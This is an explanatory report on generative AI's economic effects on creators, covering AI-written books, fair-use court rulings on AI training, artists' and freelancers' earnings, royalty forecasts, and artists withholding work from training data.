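Doubling the number of titles raises surplus by only 5%, because a book that almost no one wants adds very little to the sum. The logarithm reduces the gain further, since some sales of new titles only replace sales of old ones. Even if the new titles were as good as the old ones, surplus would rise by 58% rather than 100%.

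In their main calculation, Reimers and Waldfogel used a nested logit, which allows for the fact that readers swap one book for another more readily than they give up buying books:

surplus ∝ ln(1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ))

The number σ runs from 0, which gives the simple formula, towards 1, where books are almost interchangeable. Their preferred value is 0.443, from an earlier study of theirs. With that value, the hundred AI titles in the example would raise readers' surplus by about 2.7%, but human-written titles would sell about 4.8% fewer copies, which would cost their authors money.

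In the May version, AI books raised surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranged from 3.2% to 9.8% when Reimers and Waldfogel tried other values of σ.

Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimates considerably. In January, they wrote that AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. They hadn't yet tested individual books for AI text, and they compared the whole market before and after the new tools. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an estimate of this kind. Surplus would have fallen by 13% if average quality had dropped and the number of books had stayed the same, but it rose by about 5% because more books were released. In the abstract of their latest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel give no figure and write that AI books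 raised surplus "only modestly."

Even a modest gain may be an overestimate, because the model assumes that readers know about every title, so a bad book can never make anyone worse off. In practice, someone who scrolls past 40 machine-written thrillers to find a good one loses time, and someone who buys a bad one also loses money.

The gain also went mostly to people who read beyond the bestsellers. In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most popular new books each month drew no more ratings than before, but lower-ranked books drew more. It makes sense that the 800th most popular of 3,000 new books would draw more ratings than the 800th of 1,000.

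### What happened to revenue per novel

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the authors' side of the market. Three of the four researchers also worked on the experiment in which readers compared AI and human imitations of famous authors. The study uses a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, thrillers and fantasy, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures. Large publishers have a stake in the legal argument over AI, but the researchers chose the books without knowing what was in them.

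They obtained the full text of 14,419 books and ran every chapter through Pangram, which labels short stretches of text as human-written or not. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. The table covers each book's launch, meaning any advance orders plus the first 90 days on sale.

| Share of the book that is AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
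|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A novel with more than 25% AI text earned about half as much on average as a novel with none, which fits Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that people use AI books less. But novels with this much AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales by the spring of 2026, a far larger share than AI music has on Deezer. The most successful one took in $643,000 from about 80,000 copies in a year, and the books under one author name took in $1.7 million.

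Many people who tried AI didn't publish faster afterward. Of 824 author names that released at least one novel with more than 25% AI text, 311 released books faster in the following year than before. Of the 385 names that went on to release more such novels, 287 sped up. Some people write under several names, so these figures probably understate how much one person can produce.

In the study, the number of titles across the whole market that sold at least one copy grew 19.2-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. The average title sold therefore earned about 46% as much as before.

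However, this comparison starts from an artificially small base. The sample includes only books released since January 2023, so the first quarter contains only new books, while later quarters also contain older ones. Books usually earn most of their money soon after release, so revenue per title would have fallen even without AI.

Suppose authors release 1,000 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in each later quarter. In the first quarter, 1,000 titles earn $100,000. By the thirteenth quarter, which is how long the study's comparison runs, 13,000 titles earn $340,000. Revenue per title has fallen from $100 to about $26, although each new novel still earns as much as the first ones did. The drop to 0.46 is therefore poor evidence of dilution by itself.

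Releases did speed up, though. The number of released titles in the sample grew 38-fold over the same period. At a constant rate it would have grown 13-fold, so the average later quarter must have had about three times as many releases as the first.

Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid the small-base problem in their other comparison, which covers only the first 90 days after each novel's launch. Revenue per title was lower for 2025 novels than for 2023 novels in six of the eight genres, and in seven of eight among novels with no AI text. The second result is more convincing because it excludes AI titles, so low-earning ones can't lower the average.

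But even the launch comparison doesn't show that AI caused the fall. Revenue per title rose in 2024, when AI books were already common, and dropped in 2025. The group of novels without AI text may also have changed. If some successful authors started using AI to polish a few chapters, their books would have moved into the group with up to 25% AI text, lowering the average for the remaining authors even if none of them lost a sale. More people may also have started self-publishing for reasons unrelated to AI.

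Revenue rose only in the fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror genre, where novels without AI text earned 35% more per title in 2025 than in 2023. AI text appeared later in this genre and was less common there than in the others, so Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the fall elsewhere can't just reflect a weak year for the whole market. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one genre, and readers may simply have wanted more fantasy that year.

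They also found that novels with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in a genre when AI novels were rare, and about 63% when they were most common. Some of this drop would happen even if readers had no preference for AI novels, because the number of places is fixed and more of the titles competing for them contain AI text. The drop still matters to the authors who lose their places, since a high rank brings in new readers.

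In genres where more books were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, the lead in sales share that novels without AI text had over AI novels was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar book, so they may take more chances on AI novels. The sales data don't separate subscription reading from ordinary purchases, so the revenue figures are only a rough guide to what authors earned.

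### How both studies can be right

Reimers and Waldfogel counted how many books established authors released, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much each book earned. Suppose a romance writer used to publish two novels a year that earned $5,000 each, and now publishes three that earn $3,000 each. Output has risen by half and revenue per title has fallen by 40%, so the writer's income has dropped from $10,000 to $9,000. Some authors may be publishing more because each book earns less. Neither study measures how much individual human authors earn in a year, which would show whether they are better or worse off.

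The studies also cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel sampled every kind of e-book, including travel guides and computer manuals, the two categories where AI text was most common, and most of these books had very few readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only genre fiction and left out titles that had barely sold. This helps explain why Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in more than half of new e-books in 2025, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found it in only 37% of the novels they studied.

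Reimers and Waldfogel found that books without AI text drew about as many ratings as before, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels without AI text earned less. Both findings could be true if genre fiction writers lost readers while other writers did not, or if writers kept their readers by charging less. Ratings may also be too crude to detect a moderate fall in sales.

Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may benefit from more choice and lower prices, so the overall effect is unclear. But copyright cases are mostly about harm to authors.

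### What judges have said about dilution

In the United States, a company that copies books without permission can argue that the copying is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the market for the work or its value. Training an AI model on books involves copying them, usually in full. AI companies argue that the purpose is transformative, meaning that the model learns from the books and does something new. The dispute over dilution concerns the fourth factor, the effect on the market.

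Two federal judges in Northern California ruled on this argument in June 2025, two days apart, in cases brought by authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training was fair use. He compared it to a teacher using books to teach students, and rejected the idea that competition from non-infringing AI-generated works counts as harm, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is*.

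In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company but disagreed with Judge Alsup about market harm. He wrote that Alsup had "brush[ed] aside" the effect on the market (Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play*, 2026). He called the teacher comparison "inapt" because a teacher's students can't produce "countless competing works" in a fraction of the usual time (Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI's Fair Use Defense*). He also warned that generative AI could flood the market with endless images, songs, articles and books (Insurance Journal, 2025).

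Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had speculated about dilution without offering evidence. According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025), he thought they might well have won if they had argued the point and supported it. Goodwin notes that this part of the opinion is dicta, remarks that weren't needed to decide the case and don't bind other judges.

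He also said such evidence should address whether AI-generated and human-written books compete in the same markets, how the competition affects sales of the human-written ones, and whether the effect is likely to grow as the models improve. Chakrabarty and three colleagues, including Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, quote these questions and present their study as an answer to them. They also cite a 2025 US Copyright Office report on AI training, which they say endorsed the dilution theory. The report is influential, but courts don't have to follow it.

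The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use said little that would settle the question. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival research tool (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026)). The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case," according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

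Ross's tool did not generate new text, and it competed directly with the product whose summaries Ross had copied, as Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out. That is close to plain substitution. A novelist's complaint is different, because a customer who buys an AI-written romance hasn't bought a copy or a summary of anyone's book. (Authors Alliance, which files briefs in favor of fair use, criticizes the decision on other grounds in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), including its treatment of whether the summaries deserved copyright at all.)

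### The OpenAI case

The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases against OpenAI and Microsoft went to his court together, including suits by The New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

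Outside groups filed 56 briefs to advise the judge. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the authors and publishers, 19 for OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight for neither side. At least 44 of the 56 discuss market dilution, a theory that Kang's employer, Authors Alliance, opposed in a brief. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the US government is on OpenAI's side.

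The simplest argument for counting dilution comes from the wording of the law. The fourth fair use factor covers the effect on the "potential market for or value of" a work, and a novel loses value if thousands of substitutes reduce what it can earn. Copyright exists to give people a reason to write, and that reason weakens if a company can copy authors' books to build an AI model that makes writing unprofitable, even if the model never repeats a sentence from them.

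The Association of American Publishers warned Stein that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to books "built on the backs of their own works," according to Kang. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that better models would worry authors of genre fiction, because the models would take their place on Amazon. The prediction doesn't prove that the harm occurred, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to say that nobody could have foreseen it.

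Opponents reply that this is ordinary competition. Copyright gives Julia Quinn control over *Bridgerton*, but not over the market for Regency romances. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that Quinn has no right to keep a romance that copies none of her text out of the market, even if readers buy it instead of hers. Authors Alliance adds that a rule made for AI would not stay limited to AI. A human writer who has read hundreds of romances and publishes ten a year also crowds the market, and nobody thinks it should therefore be illegal to learn from the earlier books.

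Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that the infringement is the company's copying to train the model, not the books that people later generate with it. On this view, the competing books are evidence of the harm that the copying did. The rule wouldn't apply to human writers who buy or borrow books, because they haven't made unauthorized copies. This is a good answer to the worry about human writers, but it does less to show that copyright law should protect authors from competition by works that don't copy theirs.

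Another difficulty is that dilution harms authors as a group, whereas copyright belongs to individuals. Suppose an AI company trained its model on 100,000 novels and a court ordered it to leave one out. The model would be practically the same, and people would generate just as many competing books. Copying that one novel would therefore have had almost no effect on its author's sales. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) describes dilution as a speculative collective harm that fits poorly with individual rights. Sag filed for neither side and accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may sometimes count as harm, presumably where AI output replaces what a particular author offers.

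The usual reply is that courts don't have to look at each copy alone. In a 1994 case about a song parody, the Supreme Court said that judges should also consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Under that approach, a court would judge the copying of one novel as part of the copying of 100,000, and the combined effect could be large. If courts looked only at individual copies, a company could escape responsibility by copying from everybody.

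I think the central question is how much of the flood of machine-written books depends on copying protected books without permission. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could produce romances that sell almost as well, then unauthorized copying caused little of the harm.

Neither book study can answer this, because both count books without data on what the models used to write them were trained on. The closest evidence is the experiment with imitations of famous authors, in which expert readers preferred the AI passages only after the researchers had trained the model on each author's complete works. That suggests that copying can matter a great deal for close imitations of one writer, but it is weaker evidence about generic romances.

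Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases made up 45% of the text of the 50 top-earning novels with more than 25% AI text, compared with 38% for the 50 top-earning novels with none and 19% for award-winning literary novels. So the bestselling AI novels seem to use more wording from existing books. But the human-written bestsellers also use a lot of it, and the measure can't show that anyone copied a particular book.

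### Whose losses the evidence covers

The evidence of dilution is strongest for little-known genre-fiction authors, who are least able to pay for a lawsuit. Almost all of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample were self-published, and Reimers and Waldfogel found no change among the 200 most popular new books in each category. The plaintiffs in the OpenAI case, however, include George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, who are both famous and traditionally published. The proposed class action could include some little-known genre-fiction authors, but the court hasn't yet approved it.

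The news publishers in the case, who say that OpenAI copied 10.8 million of their works, can't rely on studies of novels, but they may have a more direct complaint. Someone who reads a news story inside ChatGPT has less reason to visit the newspaper's site, which is substitution rather than dilution. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told the court that training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT's fetching of web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably was not.

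Rights holders also argue that they are losing license fees. The Copyright Alliance, which represents them, argues that the deals AI companies have signed with news organizations and record labels prove that a market for training licenses exists. Sag replies that owners can't claim a market for transformative uses, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The rights holders' argument can become circular, since companies need to buy licenses only if training without them is illegal. More of the 56 briefs address licensing than dilution.

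Another fair use decision is pending in California, where music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to the idea that AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another hearing, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

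Stein could also avoid deciding whether dilution counts, for example by finding, as Chhabria did, that the plaintiffs haven't proved it. They now have better evidence than the authors who sued Meta had, but it is observational, comes from one store, and mostly concerns other people's books.

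## Artists' jobs and earnings, and the forecasts

The studies of books and stock pictures don't measure creators' total yearly earnings. An illustrator who sells fewer stock pictures may take on more commissions, and a novelist may earn money by teaching. Economists have looked for the overall effect in official labor statistics and on the marketplaces where clients hire freelancers. American artists' earnings have held up in the official figures so far, but freelance writers, translators and designers have lost work.

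### American artists in the official statistics

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) compares artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024. If generative AI were pushing down artists' earnings, earnings in occupations where it can do many of the tasks should have fallen relative to the others after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

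In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis ranks occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could plausibly perform or help with. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. A high score can be good or bad for workers. AI that drafts an arrangement might help a composer finish sooner, or it might let a client do without the composer.

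The earnings figures come from two government surveys. One covers people on employers' payrolls, which leaves out the self-employed. The other, the American Community Survey, covers households and so includes freelancers. Makridis used difference-in-differences, with the index in place of a simple split between affected and unaffected groups, to see whether earnings grew more slowly where the index was higher.

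In the payroll data, the estimated effect of generative AI on artists' earnings was slightly positive but not clearly different from zero. In the household data, artists in the more exposed occupations earned a little more in 2023, and some of that gain faded in 2024. Some estimates show weaker job growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023, while others don't.

Working hours changed more clearly, rising in the more exposed occupations from 2022 and staying high through 2024. If an artist still earns $900 a week but works 33 hours instead of 30, their hourly pay has fallen by 9%. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be producing more drafts and revisions without earning more for them. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can hardly explain a rise that began that year. The image generators released that spring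 and summer might explain some of it, and so might the recovery from the pandemic.

A separate Gallup survey found that about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, and that artists were more likely than other workers to use it to generate ideas. This seems more like help with early drafts than replacement, but the survey covers only people who still have work, so it would miss artists who had lost theirs.

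The study has other limitations. It compares artists with other artists, so if AI cut every artist's earnings by 5%, the estimated effect would be zero. The index measures language models, so it may miss the threat that image generators pose to illustrators. The earnings data end before the release of the image tool that started the Ghibli craze. Makridis calls the findings "cautiously optimistic" in the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), but warns that they cover only the early days of the technology.

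Otis College's *Report on the Creative Economy* (2026) also found that AI did not cause recent job losses in California's creative industries. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose over six months, though six months is a short time and Adobe sells AI tools to those professionals.

### Freelancers

The results are worse on Upwork, a large marketplace where clients post short projects and freelancers apply for them. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected fields. Designers and artists had almost the same losses after the image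 generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022.

These percentages probably understate the loss. Most freelancers get no new job in a typical month, and Hui and colleagues handled the zeros with a transformation much like the one that made the Google Books estimates hard to interpret. Their other figures are easier to interpret. A writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by about 10%, and writers who did get work got 4.7% fewer jobs, which together imply about 14% fewer jobs overall (0.9 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86).

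Experience and good reviews didn't protect freelancers. Those who had earned more in the past did no better than others, and by some estimates they did worse, though many of these estimates are imprecise. Hui and colleagues suggest that beginners may have gained more from using AI themselves. Top freelancers also charged more and barely lowered their prices, which made AI look like a bigger bargain. Expensive shoes in China had gained from cheap fakes that were clearly worse, but a client may not see much difference between ChatGPT's product description and an expert's.

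Hannane, Demirci and Zhu (2025) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that clients' posts for writing and coding jobs prone to automation fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million job posts from 2021 to 2023 into 116 groups by required skills. They used an AI model, with human checks, to label each group as work that language models could replace, assist or leave unaffected. Posts for replaceable work fell by 25% relative to unaffected work. The decline was 23% for translation between Western European languages, 52% for real estate writing and 59% for writing "About Us" pages. Demand for AI chatbot developers nearly tripled.

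However, the number of job posts for replaceable work fell by only 7%. The rest of the 25% estimate is growth that writers and translators missed while demand for unaffected skills rose. The estimate is therefore right only if demand for writing would otherwise have grown as fast as demand for those skills.

More recent figures come from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the findings. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, report that content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Writing's share of posts then fell from about 1.8% to 1.3% in one year. Art and illustration fell from about 1.2% to 1.1%, while video and animation rose from 8.6% to 10%. Clients still seem to hire people for work that ends in a finished production.

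In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) tracked company spending using data from the expense-management company Ramp. The share that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Among the companies that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by only three cents of extra spending on AI. But Stevens included only companies that were paying freelance marketplaces in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped anyway, since many companies hire freelancers for one project. The data also cover every kind of freelance work, including programming.

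### How prices fall

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelancers, and 13 fell into both groups. Most of those who expected replacement thought it would happen mainly to others, such as beginners or people in another field.

One former graphic designer said freelancers once had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charge $1 to $3. The designer blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then template websites and AI. Another freelancer described clients who offered less than the asking price and explained, "I can do this with AI, too."

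AI can therefore help clients push prices down even if they never use it themselves. Hasan argues that each freelancer has good reason to adopt AI, but that prices fall when everyone works faster. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and most were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviews therefore illustrate how prices can fall, but they can't establish how often this happens.

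### Why the two kinds of evidence can differ

Freelance marketplaces are a small part of the economy. Even companies that used them in 2021 spent less than 1% of their money there, so a large fall in work on Upwork might barely show up in national statistics. Many of the freelancers also live outside the United States, and American artists' earnings don't change when an American company stops hiring a designer in Dhaka.

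Short jobs also disappear first. Teutloff and colleagues found that the fall in replaceable work was concentrated in projects lasting one to three weeks. A client can decide not to post a $50 job, but a company that employs an illustrator would have to lay someone off and lose the illustrator's other work, such as talking to clients and fixing other people's files. Salaried jobs may therefore take longer to respond.

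Average income can also rise because low earners leave the field. Imagine 100 illustrators, half of whom earn $60,000 a year and half $10,000 from occasional commissions. Their average income is $35,000. If 20 of the low earners lose their commissions and take jobs in other fields, the average for the remaining 80 is $41,250, an increase of 18%, although nobody earns more and the group's total income has fallen from $3.5 million to $3.3 million.

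Counting the people in each occupation should reveal such departures, but Makridis's employment estimates are too mixed to be conclusive. Hui and colleagues' freelance data also leave out anyone who had given up and closed an account before April 2023, because they include only profiles that were still active then.

An occupation's average can also hide what happens to newcomers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes one study that found no systematic difference in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and another that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Those figures cover the whole economy, but if young illustrators can't get their first small commissions, the average for established illustrators could look healthy for years.

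*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed 378 verified professionals, who described overwhelmingly negative effects from generative AI, including fewer job opportunities and more stress. Most also strongly opposed using it, which could influence how they explained a lost client. Still, they can notice things that an occupational average doesn't show, such as a regular client who stops calling.

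### Forecasts of what creators will lose

The best-known forecast, which Deezer cites, comes from CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024). It estimates that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. It also forecasts that the market for AI-generated music and video will grow from €3 billion to €64 billion.

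For its *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024), the consulting firm PMP Strategy interviewed about 50 people from the music and audiovisual industries and held workshops with the royalty societies that belong to CISAC. It then estimated how much of each market AI output would take, and how much of that would come out of creators' income. The societies also helped check the assumptions.

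The forecast therefore depends on two guesses multiplied together, AI's share of the market and the fraction of AI sales that would otherwise have gone to human musicians. If all of them would have, AI could cost musicians 24% of their revenue by taking 24% of the market. If only half would have, AI would need to take 48%.

An earlier forecast by the research firm Goldmedia put 27% of music authors' revenue at risk, according to the German royalty society GEMA. GEMA commissioned the forecast with its French counterpart. The two forecasts nearly agree, but both firms were working for royalty societies. A UNESCO report in February 2026 also projected significant income losses for artists by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026).

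According to IBC, a broadcasting trade organization, the CISAC study also estimates that translators who work on dubbing and subtitles have 56% of their revenue at risk, compared with 15% to 20% for screenwriters and directors. This ranking fits the freelance data, in which translators were among the first to lose work.

Forecasts for whole occupations usually start from what machines can do. In 2017 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. A 2016 study of the separate tasks within each job put the figure for rich countries below 10%, as Teutloff and colleagues recount. Neither estimate accounts for whether customers would accept the machine's work, so neither includes a substitution rate. Frey and Osborne also counted creativity among the main obstacles to automation, so they rated most artistic jobs as fairly safe.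 In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) reassess the forecast now that generative AI has reduced those obstacles.

### The forecasts and the figures so far

Creators' total royalties have kept growing, rising by 6.6% in 2024 to a record €13.97 billion, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). AFP's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026) reports that recorded music revenue rose by 6.4% in 2025 to $31.7 billion, its eleventh straight year of growth.

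CISAC forecasts a loss compared with what creators would have earned without AI, so growth in royalties doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If royalties kept growing by 6.6% a year, they would reach about €18 billion in 2028. A 24% loss would leave €13.7 billion, about what creators collected in 2024. The forecast could therefore come true without royalties ever falling much below their 2024 level.

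The better reason to doubt the forecast for music is that AI tracks' share of the streams Deezer pays for would probably have to grow more than twentyfold by 2028 for streaming royalties to fall by a quarter. That could happen if services start recommending AI music, or if listeners stop caring who made it. The forecast is easier to believe for translation.

### Output that replaces no sale

People who think the forecasts are too gloomy often point out that most AI output doesn't replace paid work. For example, a free AI portrait of a cat replaces no commission if the person who wanted it would never have paid an artist.

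Chin and colleagues sorted a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations, excluding schoolwork, into Upwork's job categories. About 25% involved content, business or professional writing, compared with under 2% of the jobs on Upwork. Art and illustration made up 5.9% of the conversations and 1.1% of the jobs. These are shares of different totals, so they don't show how many conversations replaced a job. But they suggest that people use ChatGPT for a great deal of writing and drawing that they would never have hired anyone to do.

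The Ghibli craze leads to the same conclusion. People made 700 million images in the new image generator's first week. If one in ten had replaced a $20 purchase, illustrators would have lost $1.4 billion that week. At that rate, their losses over a year would be more than twice the recorded music industry's annual revenue, which isn't believable, so the true rate must be far lower.

However, a very low rate can still do a lot of damage, because there are so many AI pictures. Suppose people generate a billion pictures a year in a market where illustrators used to sell 10 million commissions at $50 each, for a total of $500 million. (These numbers are invented.)

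| Share of AI pictures that replace a commission | Commissions lost | Income lost | Share of illustrators' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $50 million | 10% |
| 0.24% | 2.4 million | $120 million | 24% |
| 0.5% | 5 million | $250 million | 50% |

In every row, at least 99.5% of the AI pictures don't replace a sale, so the optimists' premise is true. Yet illustrators lose between 1% and half of their income. A forecaster who counts AI pictures and guesses the share that replace a sale can therefore get almost any estimate of the loss, and researchers could not easily distinguish a share of 0.1% from one of 0.5% with a survey.

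AI output can reduce creators' income even when it doesn't replace any of their sales. Suppose a streaming service divides royalties by number of plays, and its subscribers play 100 million human-made tracks as before but also leave 25 million AI tracks running while they sleep. The human musicians' share of the royalties falls by 20%. A freelancer whose client mentions AI to get a discount also loses income without losing the job.

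It is safer to measure how far creators' sales have fallen, because that figure already includes the substitution rate. The stock-image study did this and found that sales of non-AI pictures had fallen by about a third. The studies of Upwork posts, Pixiv uploads and revenue per novel take the same approach in their own markets. Their estimates vary too much to combine into one forecast, since a loss of a third among stock photographers is a poor guide to what singers will lose.

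## Whether creators keep making work that AI can learn from

Companies that train AI models may also lose if creators do, though forecasts of creators' losses usually leave this out. Their models learned from human work, and if new work earns less, later models may have less of it to learn from.

The worry is that cheap AI imitations could create a loop. They would reduce what creators can earn from new work, so creators would make less or keep more of it off the public internet. Companies would then train their next models on a smaller and less varied supply of new human work, and the models would improve more slowly or repeat themselves more.

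There is good evidence that AI reduces creators' sales in some markets, such as stock images, and that some creators post less. Kim and colleagues, for example, measured a 10% drop in illustrators' uploads to Pixiv. There is much less evidence that this makes AI models worse. The field studies count and compare pictures, but they don't train a model on the pictures that remain.

Posting less is also different from making less. Suppose an illustrator who makes ten pictures a month and posts eight starts posting only six. If the illustrator has lost clients and now makes only eight, two fewer pictures exist each month. If the illustrator still makes ten but sends the rest only to paying subscribers, AI companies have two fewer pictures to train on, but the illustrator is making as many as before.

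Some people also withhold work for reasons other than money. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, describes "data strikes," in which people delete or withhold work so that companies can't train on it. Some fan fiction writers have taken their stories off the public internet, and others have written sexually explicit ones to spoil the training data.

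The loop might partly correct itself. If models' output grew stale, people who wanted something new would have to hire a person again, and creators' earnings would recover. But an illustrator who had spent five years in another job might not come back.

### Photographers whose pictures became training data

The clearest evidence about training comes from Unsplash, a large site for free stock photos. In 2020 it released 25,000 of its pictures for companies to train commercial AI systems on. Christian Peukert and four colleagues compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with those who didn't. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, published by Esade, the Spanish business school where one of the team works, summarizes the results.

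Photographers with pictures in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures than other photographers and were more likely to leave the site. The gap widened after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and so did photographers with more pictures in the dataset.

These photographers gave their pictures away on Unsplash, so they weren't reacting to lost sales there. They may have objected to the training itself or worried that it would help AI compete with their paid work elsewhere, but the researchers didn't ask them their reasons.

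Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service whose rules bar AI training. This suggests that some would keep contributing if they could refuse training. But they may have joined for the money, and photographers whose work Unsplash chose for the dataset might have been more likely to join anyway.

Many of the photographers also posted on Instagram, where their uploads did not change significantly, so they hadn't simply moved their pictures there. They probably hadn't stopped taking pictures either, since that should have reduced their Instagram posts too.

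Over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by around 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. These changes are much smaller than 40%, presumably because most of the site's photographers had no pictures in the dataset.

It is hard to say what this implies for AI training today. The comparison was possible only because Unsplash released some people's pictures and not others'. If a company trains on everything it can find online, many more people have a reason to hold back. But each photographer may see less point in leaving a site, because leaving one site no longer does much to keep their work out of training data.

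### Artists on a site that added an image generator

DeviantArt, an art site with more than 75 million members, launched its own image generator, DreamUp, on November 11, 2022. By default, it included everyone's art in the training data. Two days later it reversed the default, but artists kept objecting. Some closed their accounts or stopped posting, and in January 2023 artists sued the company.

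In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) followed 4,947 artists who didn't use AI and whose work DeviantArt had featured before 2021. Of these, 4,388 made digital art and 559 made crafts such as jewelry, dolls and woodwork. Lin used the craft artists as the comparison group because image generators can produce digital art but not physical objects.

After DreamUp arrived, digital artists posted about 21% fewer works relative to craft artists. The artists had been posting about 1.4 works a month, so this is roughly one fewer every three months. The estimate depends on the method. An ordinary linear regression gives 12%, which could be due to chance, and versions that limit the influence of unusually prolific or erratic artists give 10% to 19%. Some of the gap comes from craft artists posting slightly more than before. But Lin couldn't include people who had closed their accounts before the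 data was collected, so the true fall may be larger.

Lin also looked at 1,467 artists who had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists among them cut their DeviantArt posts by about 24%, although the estimate is only borderline significant in this smaller group. Their Instagram posts fell by 6% or rose by 4%, depending on the method, and neither change is clearly different from zero. The artists seem to have made as much work as before but posted less of it on DeviantArt.

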